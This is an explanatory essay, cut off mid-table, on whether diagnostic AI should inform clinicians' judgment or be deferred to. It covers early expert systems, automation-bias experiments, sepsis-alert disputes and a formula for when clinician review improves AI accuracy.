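# Diagnostic AI as an aid to clinicians' understanding or as an authority they defer to

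## What diagnostic AI does and the two roles proposed for it

Diagnostic AI is software that uses images, medical records, test results or conversation to suggest or rank diagnoses, or to flag disease. Radiology departments use it to look for tumours on scans, hospital wards use it to watch for patients who are getting worse, and doctors describe puzzling cases to chatbots. Clinicians, developers and regulators disagree about how much authority its output should have. Some think clinicians should treat it as evidence to weigh with everything else they know about the patient. Others think that once a system has proved more accurate than the clinicians using it, they should normally accept its conclusion.

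### How clinicians reach a diagnosis

A diagnosis names the condition that accounts for a patient's illness, and clinicians seldom reach it in one step. Suppose a 60-year-old comes to an emergency department with chest pain. The doctor starts with a list of possible causes in rough order of likelihood, called the differential diagnosis or simply the differential: a heart attack, a blood clot in the lung, a tear in the aorta, acid reflux, a strained muscle. The doctor then revises the order using a heart tracing and a blood test, and at some point stops testing and acts. When to stop depends on how dangerous the possible causes are as well as how likely they are. A torn aorta can kill within hours, so a doctor may order a scan to rule it out even when reflux is much more likely.

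Randolph Miller, a physician who began working on diagnostic programs as a medical student in 1973, thought that many of their designers had misunderstood diagnosis. In *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*, Miller (2010) rejected the idea that diagnosis means matching a case to a disease name in a single step. History, physical signs and test results arrive over days or months, and sometimes treatment serves as a test, because a patient's response to a drug can point to one disease over another. Miller concluded that software should only ever be an adjunct to the clinician. This follows well enough for a program that receives a case once, as a finished list of findings, but less clearly for software that can question a patient and request further tests as the illness develops.

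Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a test or an AI flags, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. If an AI with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity assesses 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease, it flags 90 of the sick patients and misses 10. It clears 810 of the 900 healthy patients and wrongly flags the other 90, so only half of the 180 flagged patients have the disease. If only 10 of the 1,000 patients had the disease, the same AI would flag 9 sick patients and 99 healthy ones, and only one flag in twelve would be correct. How far a flag shifts the differential diagnosis therefore depends on how common the disease is among the patients assessed.

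### Three kinds of system

Image classifiers sort pictures into categories, such as cancer and not cancer. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, discusses software that identifies plasma cells in bone marrow. The proportion of these white blood cells in the marrow helps doctors decide whether a patient has multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The classifier calculates a probability for each category but usually reports only the most probable one. In Gitau's example, a borderline cell has a 52% probability of being a plasma cell and a 48% probability of being a precursor B-cell. The pathologist sees only the label "plasma cell", the same label a cell at 99% would get. The World Health Organization's criteria for myeloma require plasma cells to make up at least 10% of the marrow, so counting several borderline cells as plasma cells can put a patient above that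 threshold and lead to chemotherapy.

Overall accuracy can hide failures of this sort. Gitau points out that plasma cells may make up as little as 1% of a sample. Even if they made up 5%, a classifier that labelled every cell "not a plasma cell" would be 95% accurate but have a sensitivity of zero.

Risk scores give the clinician a number, often with an alert when it passes a threshold. Some come from machine-learning models that draw on hundreds of entries in a patient's record. Others, such as the National Early Warning Score, are sums that anyone can do on paper. British hospitals use this score to spot patients who are deteriorating. It gives points for abnormal breathing rate, blood oxygen, blood pressure, pulse, temperature and alertness, and a total of seven or more should trigger an emergency response.

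A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that has learned from a great deal of text and can discuss a case in ordinary language. The clinician types in the history and results and gets back several paragraphs containing a differential, points for and against each candidate, and perhaps a suggestion for the next test. The clinician can then ask about a candidate that the list left out. The response is much more like a colleague's opinion than a label or a number, although the written reasons may not match the calculation that produced the answer.

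### Evidence or verdict

In the first role, the AI supplies reasons and evidence, and the clinician decides how much weight to give them. Göndöcs and Dörfler (2024), in *AI in medical diagnosis*, interviewed 17 dermatologists about diagnosing melanoma, a skin cancer, and divided the work into a prediction and a judgment. A dermatologist working alone does both at once. With AI, the software makes the prediction, and the dermatologist then makes the judgment, considering whatever the algorithm leaves out. The dermatologists described what they expected and wanted, which may differ from what they would do in a busy clinic. Eleven of them worked at the same private clinic, where Göndöcs was a manager.

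A bare prediction such as "melanoma, 80%" also gives a dermatologist little evidence to weigh, much as a stranger's opinion would. The dermatologist has more to weigh when the software also marks the part of the lesion that influenced its prediction, lists the findings that fit the prediction poorly, or shows how often it has been wrong on similar cases.

In the second role, the AI's conclusion determines the diagnosis. This can happen in AI-assisted care when a clinician sees the output and formally makes the decision but is expected to follow the AI. Autonomous diagnostic AI is designed for this role, and its results take effect without a clinician reviewing them.

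The case for this second role is stronger than its critics sometimes admit. Doctors already rely on results they don't check themselves, such as a potassium level from the laboratory. If an AI is right more often than the clinician using it, an override, which is a clinician's decision to replace the AI's conclusion with another, will do more harm than good unless the clinician can tell when the AI is wrong. Whether clinicians can do this has to be tested by experiment rather than assumed from their professional standing. Where the AI is more accurate and clinicians cannot identify its errors, deference, or giving the AI's conclusion more weight than one's own assessment, could be the responsible course.

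However, a potassium level is an input to a diagnosis, while a diagnostic AI may output the diagnosis itself. For the chest-pain patient, even perfectly accurate probabilities would not settle whether a small chance of a torn aorta justifies a scan, because that also depends on the patient's other illnesses and wishes.

### Opacity and authority

Arguments about these roles often treat two separate questions as one. The first is whether a person can trace the model's calculation from inputs to result. A model is interpretable if a person can do this, and opaque, or a "black box", if the calculation is too complex. The second is whether the clinician may challenge the output, and how much time, paperwork or blame that would involve.

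The CT scanner, though not diagnostic AI, is an opaque tool that doctors challenge freely. Its computer builds images from X-ray measurements at many angles, using mathematics that few clinicians could reproduce. Yet radiologists dismiss a streak as an artefact of a metal hip, ask for a repeat, or set a scan aside because it does not fit the patient. Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, thought that doctors had adopted CT largely because it gave them faster and more reliable information and left the management of the patient to them. Automated history-taking was also accurate and reliable but had not caught on, and Teach and Shortliffe suspected that doctors saw it as a threat to work they regarded as their own.

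Staff can defer to the National Early Warning Score even though nothing in it is hidden. A patient whose chronic lung disease keeps blood oxygen permanently low may collect points every day without being any sicker than usual. If the ward's protocol requires an emergency call at a total of seven, staff may make the call without looking at where the points came from, because the protocol gives them no reason to check, even though checking would take only seconds.

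Making a model interpretable does not by itself give clinicians permission to disagree with it, and a hospital can let its staff overrule an opaque model. In practice, though, interpretability affects how clinicians can disagree. A clinician who disputes an unexplained label can only set their own reading against the model's. If the grounds for the label are visible, the clinician may find the specific one that is wrong.

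### The dispute before machine learning

Mechanical aids to diagnosis predate most hospital computers. *Digital Futures Past* (2019) describes one that physicians in New York and engineers at IBM built in the late 1950s. They based it on a diagnostic slide rule by the British physician F.A. Nash, which worked by lining up cardboard strips that stood for symptoms and signs.

MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, could explain its advice to doctors. It used several hundred if-then rules to advise on serious infections. One rule was roughly that if an organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and grows without oxygen, there is suggestive evidence that it is *Bacteroides*. Doctors answered the program's questions and could request explanations as they went. In the *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation*, a user who is asked whether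 the patient has a risk factor for tuberculosis types a question mark and gets a list of what counts, including a positive skin test and scarring on a chest X-ray. Typing WHY displayed the rule that had prompted a question, and typing HOW displayed the steps behind a conclusion. A doctor who knew that a sample was contaminated could therefore find the rule that relied on it and discount the result. MYCIN still determined the questions and the recommendation, and it never entered routine clinical use.

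In a 1981 survey, Shortliffe and Teach then asked 146 physicians what they wanted. Of these, 85 had signed up for a Stanford course on medical computing, and the other 61 had ties to Stanford. The physicians rated 15 possible demands from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important).

| What the program should do | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions | 1.42 |
| Display common sense | 0.75 |
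| Simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
| Never make an error in treatment planning | −0.25 |
| Never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| Become the standard for acceptable practice | −0.80 |

Explanation ranked first of all 15 and authority last, with freedom from error not far above it. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would reject a program that "dogmatically offers advice", however accurate it was. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than this wording suggests, because nearly half of the respondents had no experience of computers, only 41% of the physicians approached outside the course replied, and respondents had mostly never used the programs they were rating. The survey is good evidence of what doctors of the time thought they ought to want. It also shows that they worried little about deference, since on average they thought such programs were unlikely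 to diminish judgment or force physicians to think like a computer.

At the University of Pittsburgh, Randolph Miller was meanwhile working on INTERNIST-1, a program for the whole of internal medicine. It stored its knowledge as disease profiles with simple numerical weights. In the profile for alcoholic hepatitis, an inflammation of the liver, jaundice has a 1, meaning that the disease is an unusual cause of jaundice, and a 3, meaning that about half of the patients with the disease are jaundiced. Anyone could read these numbers, but they did not show how the program reached its answer in a given case. Miller, Pople and Myers (1982), in *Internist-I, an Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, counted the program's inability to explain its "thinking" among its faults and judged it too unreliable for clinical use.

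The user mostly entered findings and answered the program's questions, which took 60 to 90 minutes per case. In *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, Miller and Masarie (1990) turned against this design, in which a doctor brings a case to the machine and waits for a diagnosis. They argued that the ambition behind it was part of the reason few clinicians used diagnostic programs. Miller later explained that few clinicians lose all their diagnostic ability when they meet a difficult case.

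Their replacement, Quick Medical Reference (QMR), was a set of tools that answered narrower questions in seconds or minutes. A doctor could enter a suspected diagnosis and see which findings it explained, which expected findings were absent, and what to check next. In *Two and one-half Millennia And Four Decades of Clinical Decision Support*, a lecture on the history of the field, Miller (2002) called the clinician the system's "pilot" and argued that evaluations should measure the person and the program together.

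INTERNIST-1 is weak evidence against the oracle itself, because the system was also slow, unreliable according to its makers, and available only to people with an account on a research computer at Stanford. Nobody had yet offered doctors a fast and accurate oracle. The idea of an oracle was also still disputed. In 1990 the *Journal of Medicine and Philosophy* published Mazoue's "Diagnosis without doctors" and, immediately after it, a paper in which Miller argued that "people, not machines, understand patients' problems".

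Perry Miller, a different researcher, had already built an anaesthesia system, ATTENDING, in which the doctor went first. The doctor entered a plan for the patient, and the program then critiqued it. Miller (1983), in *Medical Plan-Analysis*, made the discussion of risks and the trade-offs between them central to the method. He contrasted it with programs that simulate a physician's decisions and so in effect try to tell physicians how to practise, and he saw potential medical, social and medicolegal advantages in leaving the plan with the doctor. ATTENDING was first used experimentally, to teach anaesthesia residents, and newer systems have revived the approach. Because the doctor needs the ability and the time to produce a plan worth criticising, critique is least useful in places with too few specialists, where diagnostic AI is most attractive.

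## How an AI output ends a clinician's questioning

Users of ATTENDING had to enter a plan before the program responded. With much of today's diagnostic AI, a result is already attached when the clinician opens the case. A clinician who accepts that result may have checked that it fits the patient, or may have stopped investigating on seeing it.

Automation bias means accepting automated advice without adequate checking, so that its errors become the user's. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. An early explanation, from Skitka and colleagues, was that automated cues make people less likely to "put forth the cognitive effort to seek out other diagnostic information". *Black Box Warning*, an article on LLMs in infectious disease medicine, quotes the passage.

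Deference can be reasonable when the AI is more accurate than the clinician. Automation bias is a problem because the clinician would have accepted a wrong result just as readily.

### Errors of commission and omission

A clinician makes an error of commission by following wrong advice, such as treating a blood clot that isn't there because software flagged one. In an error of omission, the clinician misses something because the software didn't flag it. Omissions are harder to catch, since a false flag at least gives the clinician a place on the scan to check and disagree with.

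The way software displays its results can add to this difference. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) uses data on 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists at a large US academic health system to study software that checks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung. When the software detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and shows a bright orange alert with a preview of the suspicious image. When it detects none, the scan keeps its place in the queue and gets a grey indicator. Radiologists agreed with 84% of the positive results and 97% of the negative ones.

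High agreement on negative results is partly to be expected if most of the scans the software clears are in fact clear. But earlier studies cited by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues put the sensitivity of such software at 88%. At that rate, it misses 12 of every 100 patients who have a clot, and those patients depend on a radiologist who has just seen a grey indicator. The radiologists still diagnosed a clot on 2–3% of the scans the software had cleared, so they had not stopped looking. Agreement rates do not measure how many clots both the software and the radiologists missed.

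The main experiments on automation bias planted wrong advice and watched whether clinicians followed it, so they reveal more about commission than omission.

### A single confident answer

When a junior colleague suggests a diagnosis, a senior doctor can hear hesitation and ask what it is based on. An AI's answer often lacks such cues. In *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, a consultant surgeon said that a junior doctor's mistakes usually show, partly through "the uncertainty in their voice". The surgeon added that an AI may be confidently wrong and that a junior doctor may not feel able to question it. Seventeen of the 22 professionals in the study raised this concern.

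Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested whether doctors with training in AI would still follow wrong advice. Their randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, appeared in *NEJM AI* in 2026. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on LLMs that included how to evaluate their answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual references. Half were offered unaltered recommendations for every case, and the other half were offered recommendations into which the researchers had put errors for three of the six cases. According to the trial's entry on MedPath, a database of clinical trials, the errors were meant to be subtle but detectable by trained doctors.

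Three physicians marked the answers without knowing who had received which advice. Participants earned points for plausible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, their final choice and sensible next steps, under the scheme in the trial's advance registration, *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025). Physicians who received accurate advice averaged 84.9%, and those who received some flawed advice averaged 73.3%. Their accuracy on the top diagnosis alone was 90.5% and 76.1%, respectively.

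These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because the second group also had three cases with accurate advice. If both groups did equally well on those three, the overall difference of 11.6 points reflects a difference of about 23 points on the other three. Some physicians may also never have read the flawed advice, since only about 70% of participants in either group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

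*When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of the flawed cases. A 55-year-old woman has trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids, and weakness that gets worse as the day goes on. Her blood contains antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease in which the immune system disrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The planted recommendation is a diagnosis of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), in which the nerve cells that control movement die. Treatment usually controls myasthenia, whereas ALS usually kills within a few years.

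Trouble swallowing fits both diseases. Drooping eyelids count against ALS, which usually spares the muscles around the eyes, and weakness that builds up over the day is typical of myasthenia. The antibodies also suggest myasthenia. However, the recommendation supported ALS by citing an electromyogram, a test of electrical activity in the muscles that can show the nerve damage ALS causes, which the physicians had never been given. A doctor who weighed the findings one by one would probably have rejected ALS, and checking the case notes would have shown that the electromyogram did not exist. But the recommendation seemed to come with evidence, so a doctor who read it as a summary of the case had little reason to do either.

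The trial had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether partly flawed advice was worse than none. Bihorac points out that it also cannot show how much the course helped, because everyone took it. Physicians were still vulnerable to flawed advice after 20 hours of training, and researchers have since tried adding a behavioural nudge in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

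Specialist knowledge may protect clinicians from AI errors better than general training in AI does. RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap* describes a South Korean study of radiologists who consulted an LLM. When the LLM gave a wrong diagnosis with a well-written explanation, radiologists who specialised in that type of imaging resisted the diagnosis, while those without that background accepted it.

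### Advice that arrives first

An early suggestion can affect which evidence a clinician looks for. Suppose software suggests acid reflux for the 60-year-old with chest pain before the doctor has asked any questions. The doctor asks about meals and heartburn, and the answers fit reflux well enough that the doctor doesn't ask whether the pain came on suddenly and spread to the back, which would point to a torn aorta. The doctor feels they have checked the diagnosis, but they asked only about reflux. Some systems now offer suggestions this early. The one in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* did so during the conversation, while physicians were still forming hypotheses, and the researchers saw a sign of overreliance.

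In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 experiment, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. The radiologists rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps decide whether a woman needs further tests. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

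| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of readers did about equally well when the AI's suggestion was correct. Experience made a clear difference only when the suggestion was wrong, and even the most experienced readers got fewer than half of those cases right. *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, reports that this most experienced group consisted of five people, with more than 15 years' experience on average. Inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow a suggestion that put the mammogram in too high a category, which in a clinic could lead to unnecessary tests for healthy women.

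The radiologists had some reason to trust the system. They had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row, and nobody had told them the system was fake. However, they also had the mammogram in front of them and were trained to read it without help.

*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, reports an experiment in which clinicians deferred more to the AI's suggestion when they saw it before forming their own judgment. The effect was particularly strong when an LLM's explanation came first. Dratsch and colleagues did not vary the order in which radiologists saw the image and the suggestion.

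In a trial that Bihorac describes, researchers at Stanford and Microsoft gave 70 US physicians written cases. Reasoning scores averaged 85% when the AI gave the first opinion and 82% when the physician did, a difference that was not statistically significant. This result is compatible with the previous finding, though it seems to point the other way. If an AI is usually right, deferring to it need not lower the average score, and seeing its opinion first would do harm only in the cases it gets wrong.

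### The cost of checking

A clinician who doubts a result still needs the time and means to check it. For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022), Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina spent ten months observing 40 radiologists in three departments of a US teaching hospital and documented more than 1,000 cases. Each department had an AI tool that gave results without reasons. The radiologists formed their own judgment before looking at the tool's result, and in most cases the two differed.

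The chest radiologists were looking for nodules, small growths that can be lung cancer, and they investigated these differences. They zoomed in on the area the tool had marked, scrolled through neighbouring slices of the CT scan, changed the contrast and looked up earlier scans. For one doctor, the tool marked three nodules that he had not. He examined each one, accepted two and rejected the third. The tool gave no explanation, but the CT scan contained enough information for him to check what it had marked.

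The breast radiologists had much less time. Each assessed more than 100 patients a day, averaging under three minutes per patient. The tool often marked areas they had already judged normal, and they usually glanced at the marks and dismissed them. One told the researchers, "It's not worth my time to evaluate it."

In the third department, doctors estimated the maturity of children's bones by comparing an X-ray of the hand with a textbook of standard images spaced a year apart. Their AI tool gave ages to the month, such as 6 years and 4 months. When its answer differed from theirs, they could only look again at the same X-ray and book, and they rarely changed their minds.

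Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that clinicians are more likely to question an AI when it reduces their uncertainty and when they have time and other rich sources of evidence to check it against. They warn that clinicians who do not question it will blindly accept or ignore its results. In the two departments where radiologists did not question the AI, they mostly ignored its results. Ignoring them also ends the questioning, and it wastes any correct advice. One likely reason the radiologists did not obey the AI is that they had already read the image themselves.

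An explanation could make checking quicker, for instance by showing which part of an image led to the result. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this in a randomised study (*JAMA*, 2023) of 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays. They then judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition.

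*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, an article by Malcom and Smith from the university's medical centre, describes how the researchers built the bias in. One model, for example, gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians saw only the model's predictions. The other half also saw a heat map of the parts of the X-ray the prediction was based on. When the model was biased, the heat map sometimes highlighted plainly irrelevant parts, such as areas of low bone density in an elderly patient.

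The clinicians first diagnosed two patients without AI, and 73% of their diagnoses were correct. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives the figures with AI:

| What clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% |
| Standard model | 75.9% |
| Standard model with heat map | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% |
| Biased model with heat map | 63.9% |

Unlike Qazi's trial, this experiment has an unaided baseline, and it shows that a bad model can leave clinicians worse off than no model. The heat map recovered 2.2 of the 11.3 points lost, which was not statistically significant. A clinician who sees bone highlighted has to realise that it has nothing to do with pneumonia, and then conclude that the prediction is unsound. Two-thirds of participants had not known that AI could be systematically biased by patients' characteristics. Applied Radiology's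 *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) reports that, in some experiments, pointing to part of an image may even have made physicians rely on the AI too much.

Checking an AI output properly sometimes requires another test, another appointment or a second specialist. In *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems* (2026), Mahdavi, White and colleagues studied software that interprets stress echocardiograms, ultrasound images of the heart at rest and under exertion. Doctors use these images to look for narrowed coronary arteries. In data from 854 patients in a British trial, the software and the clinician agreed in 512 cases (60%) and disagreed in 113 (13%). In most of the remaining cases, the software rejected the scan because of poor image quality. When both gave a clear answer, they agreed 82% of the time.

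In 77 of the 113 disagreements, the clinician saw signs of disease and the software reported low risk, and in the other 36 it was the reverse. These figures do not show which was right, or whether the disagreement changed what the clinician did next.

Mahdavi and colleagues also surveyed 61 British consultant cardiologists about AI tools in general. The consultants said they would need to be 69% sure of their own judgement to take no further action if they had found coronary disease and an AI had not, and 65% sure if the AI had found it and they had not. If they disagreed with the AI, most would order more tests, and others would consult a colleague or review the patient's records. Mahdavi and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to seek confirmation rather than as automation bias.

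The survey is weaker evidence than Jabbour's experiment because it records what cardiologists think they would do after noticing a disagreement, and automation bias often prevents clinicians from noticing one. The answers do show that disagreement can lead to extra testing. If every conflict leads to another scan, some patients will have unnecessary tests, and a busy department will have a reason to discourage disagreement.

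### When disagreement needs permission

Some clinicians notice that an output looks wrong, have good reason to doubt it, and follow it anyway. The best-known disputes over this in the United States concern alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs quick treatment.

Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* recounts the experience of Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California. An alert flagged one of her patients for sepsis. She was sure it was wrong and thought the algorithm had not accounted for the patient's leukaemia. As she understood the rules, she had to follow the sepsis protocol unless a physician approved an override, and she could face discipline if she was wrong. She drew the patient's blood, which carried a risk of infection, and the test was negative.

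UC Davis disputed her account of the rules. It said its protocols were recommended rather than required, that nurses should use their clinical judgment and contact the physician, and that they would not face discipline for an override unless it was "blatantly against standards of care". Both accounts may be accurate. Even under a permissive policy, following an alert is safer for the nurse, because following a false alert still complies with the protocol, while overriding a true one may mean having to explain why a patient went untreated.

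In the second case, from Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, the treatment itself was dangerous. Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Nevada, was caring for an elderly woman with very low blood pressure when a sepsis alert appeared. The charge nurse told him to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart had noticed a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone, a sign that her kidneys were failing, and warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse repeated the instruction because of the alert, and Hart refused. A physician who overheard them prescribed dopamine, which raised the woman's blood pressure without the extra fluid. The hospital would not discuss the case but said that AI supports its staff's judgment and does not replace it.

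These are individual accounts from nurses, and Beebe is also a union representative. A survey of 1,042 registered nurses by the union National Nurses United, cited in Becker's Hospital Review, gives some idea of how widespread the problem may be. In the survey, 24% said AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were against patients' interests. Of those nurses, 17% said they could override the algorithm, 34% said they needed permission from a physician or supervisor, and 31% said they could not override it. The union has an interest in the subject, and the survey did not establish whether the nurses were right about the patients.

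There is a reasonable case for strict protocols, because sepsis can kill quickly and its early signs are easy to overlook on a busy ward. A blood test is a small burden by comparison, so a hospital may sensibly accept many unnecessary tests to catch one patient in time. The case is much weaker for giving a litre of fluid to a patient with failing kidneys. It also depends on reasonably accurate alerts. Researchers at the University of Michigan (2024) found that the Epic Sepsis Model, part of a records system that serves about half of US patients, could not separate high-risk from low-risk patients before they had received treatment. The university suggested that the model may have been picking up doctors' own suspicions. If so, a doctor who takes an alert as independent confirmation of sepsis may be counting the same suspicion twice. Epic says that studies in clinical settings found better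 outcomes with its model, and that a newer version performs better.

Staff who cannot see the reason for an alert may make one up. *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* describes fieldwork by the researcher Elish on another hospital's sepsis system. Elish met a nurse who wrongly believed that the system searched records for keywords. A doctor told colleagues to trust the system because it was probably smarter than they were.

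Clinicians override older rule-based warnings, such as drug-interaction alerts, about half the time, the radiologist Curtis Langlotz told Knowable Magazine. A doctor can use ordinary medical knowledge to judge a drug warning and dismiss it. Clinicians can treat warnings from some sepsis systems in much the same way. An earlier Scientific American article describes one system that lists the reasons for its warning in a corner of the patient's record and lets staff keep working without acknowledging it.

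### Planted errors and ordinary practice

In Qazi's trial, half of the recommendations in one group contained errors, and in the main part of Dratsch's experiment, 30% of suggestions were wrong. A hospital would probably soon stop using an AI that failed this often. Researchers plant so many errors because they could not otherwise measure how clinicians respond to them with only a few dozen participants. The results therefore estimate what happens when advice is wrong, but not how often clinicians err in practice.

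Whether an AI helps overall depends on its error rate. In Jabbour's study, the standard model without heat maps raised accuracy by 2.9 points, and the biased model lowered it by 11.3. If less than about a fifth of a hospital's patients triggered the bias and the rest got predictions as good as the standard model's, the AI would raise average accuracy. The patients who triggered the bias, such as people over 80, would still be worse off.

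Rare errors could also be harder to spot. A radiologist who sees a wrong suggestion every few minutes may become suspicious, whereas one who has seen hundreds of correct results has little reason to expect the next to be wrong. On the other hand, vignette studies leave out much of what protects real patients. Participants cannot examine the patient again, wait a day to see what happens, or ask a colleague, and they know that nobody will be harmed if they are wrong.

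Evidence from practice is more mixed than the experiments. *Black Box Warning* cites research in which clinicians rejected most of a computer's incorrect diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, but accepted a quarter of them, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drugs. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, found no sign that doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments into their notes. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish notes written with the chatbot's help from notes written without it. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but the notes would also look alike if the chatbot mostly suggested what the doctors would have written anyway.

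In the lung-clot study, which covered several years of routine use, radiologists rejected 30% of the software's positive results in the first year and 12% in the second, after which the rate levelled off. Some radiologists still rejected half of the positive results, while others accepted nearly all of them. Over the same period, the number of lung-clot scans each radiologist read per month almost doubled, from 5.3 to 10.4, while patients' death rates stayed roughly the same.

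Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues offer two explanations for the fall. Radiologists may have learned that the software was usually right about the clots they had doubted, or they may have stopped checking so carefully. Overall death rates are too crude to settle the question, since a few wrongly diagnosed clots would hardly change them. Researchers would need to know whether the flags that radiologists stopped rejecting were correct, but only 3.8% of patients whose first scan went through the software had another scan within 30 days.

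## Whether a clinician's check makes AI diagnoses better or worse

Automation bias is a failure to reject wrong advice. Clinicians can also reject right advice, and if most of an AI's answers are right, they have many more chances to make this second mistake than the first. Whether their checking improves on the AI depends on how many of its wrong answers they correct and how many of its right answers they overturn.

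### The arithmetic of checking

Suppose an AI is right in a share *a* of cases. A clinician reviews every case, overturns a share *c* of the AI's right answers and corrects a share *w* of its wrong ones. The accuracy of the final diagnoses is then

*a*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *a*)*w*

The first term is the right answers that survive the review, and the second is the wrong answers that the clinician puts right. Reviewing raises accuracy only if the corrections, (1 − *a*)*w*, outnumber the right answers lost, *ac*. Dividing both by *c*(1 − *a*) gives the condition

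*w*/*c* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

If an AI is right 80% of the time, a clinician's review improves accuracy only when the clinician is more than 4 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to overturn a right one. The clinician has to be more than 9 times as likely if the AI is right 90% of the time, and more than 99 times as likely if it is right 99% of the time.

Take a clinician who overturns 8.9% of right answers and corrects 40% of wrong ones, and give this clinician 1,000 patients:

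| | AI right 80% of the time | AI right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Right before review | 800 | 900 |
| Right answers overturned | 71 | 80 |
| Wrong answers corrected | 80 | 40 |
| Right after review | 809 | 860 |

The clinician's review raises the weaker AI's accuracy from 80% to about 81% and lowers the stronger one's from 90% to 86%. Review by this clinician would neither raise nor lower the overall accuracy of an AI that is right about 82% of the time. Patients still do better with the stronger AI, reviewed or not, but the review reduces the improvement they get from it.

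The formula does not include the clinician's accuracy when working alone. A doctor who gets fewer diagnoses right than the AI can still improve the AI's diagnoses by changing only answers that the physical examination plainly contradicts, while an excellent diagnostician can make them worse by overruling the AI too freely.

In Dratsch's mammography experiment, the most experienced radiologists got 17.7% of cases wrong when the AI's suggestion was right, and 45.5% of cases right when it was wrong. At those rates, their reading would improve on the AI's diagnoses only if the AI was right less than 72% of the time. For inexperienced readers, this break-even point was 49%. The figures are rough because they come from 27 readers and errors planted in the suggestions, but they put the break-even point low even for specialists who can see the image.

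The formula counts every error equally, but missing a torn aorta is far worse than ordering an unnecessary scan. In the 90% example, the clinician changes 80 right answers to wrong ones and corrects 40 wrong ones, so the review still reduces total harm if the average correction prevents more than twice the harm that the average new error causes. Weighting errors by harm can also make the review look worse, if clinicians tend to dismiss rare and dangerous diagnoses that the AI got right.

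It also treats *c* and *w* as fixed while the AI improves. Clinicians may learn to overrule a better AI less often, which lowers *c*. They may stop checking its diagnoses, or the remaining errors may be ones nobody can spot, and either would lower *w*. A single value of *a* hides differences between patients. An AI that is right 90% of the time overall might be right only 60% of the time in people over 80. The clinician in the table would raise accuracy in that group to about 71%, while lowering it for everyone else.

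### Trials of doctors working with AI

Medical informatics long expected a human and a computer together to outperform either alone. BMJ's *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) presents this as the field's "fundamental theorem." Charles Friedman's original version, from 2009, was the weaker claim that a person with an information resource does better than the same person without it.

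Critics of the stronger version usually cite a trial from late 2023. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, alongside their usual references, and the rest had only the references. Graders marked both the reasoning and the diagnosis without knowing whose answers they were reading. The researchers also had GPT-4 answer the cases by itself.

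| Who answered | Median score per case |
|---|---|
| Physicians with references only | 74% |
| Physicians with GPT-4 and references | 76% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% |

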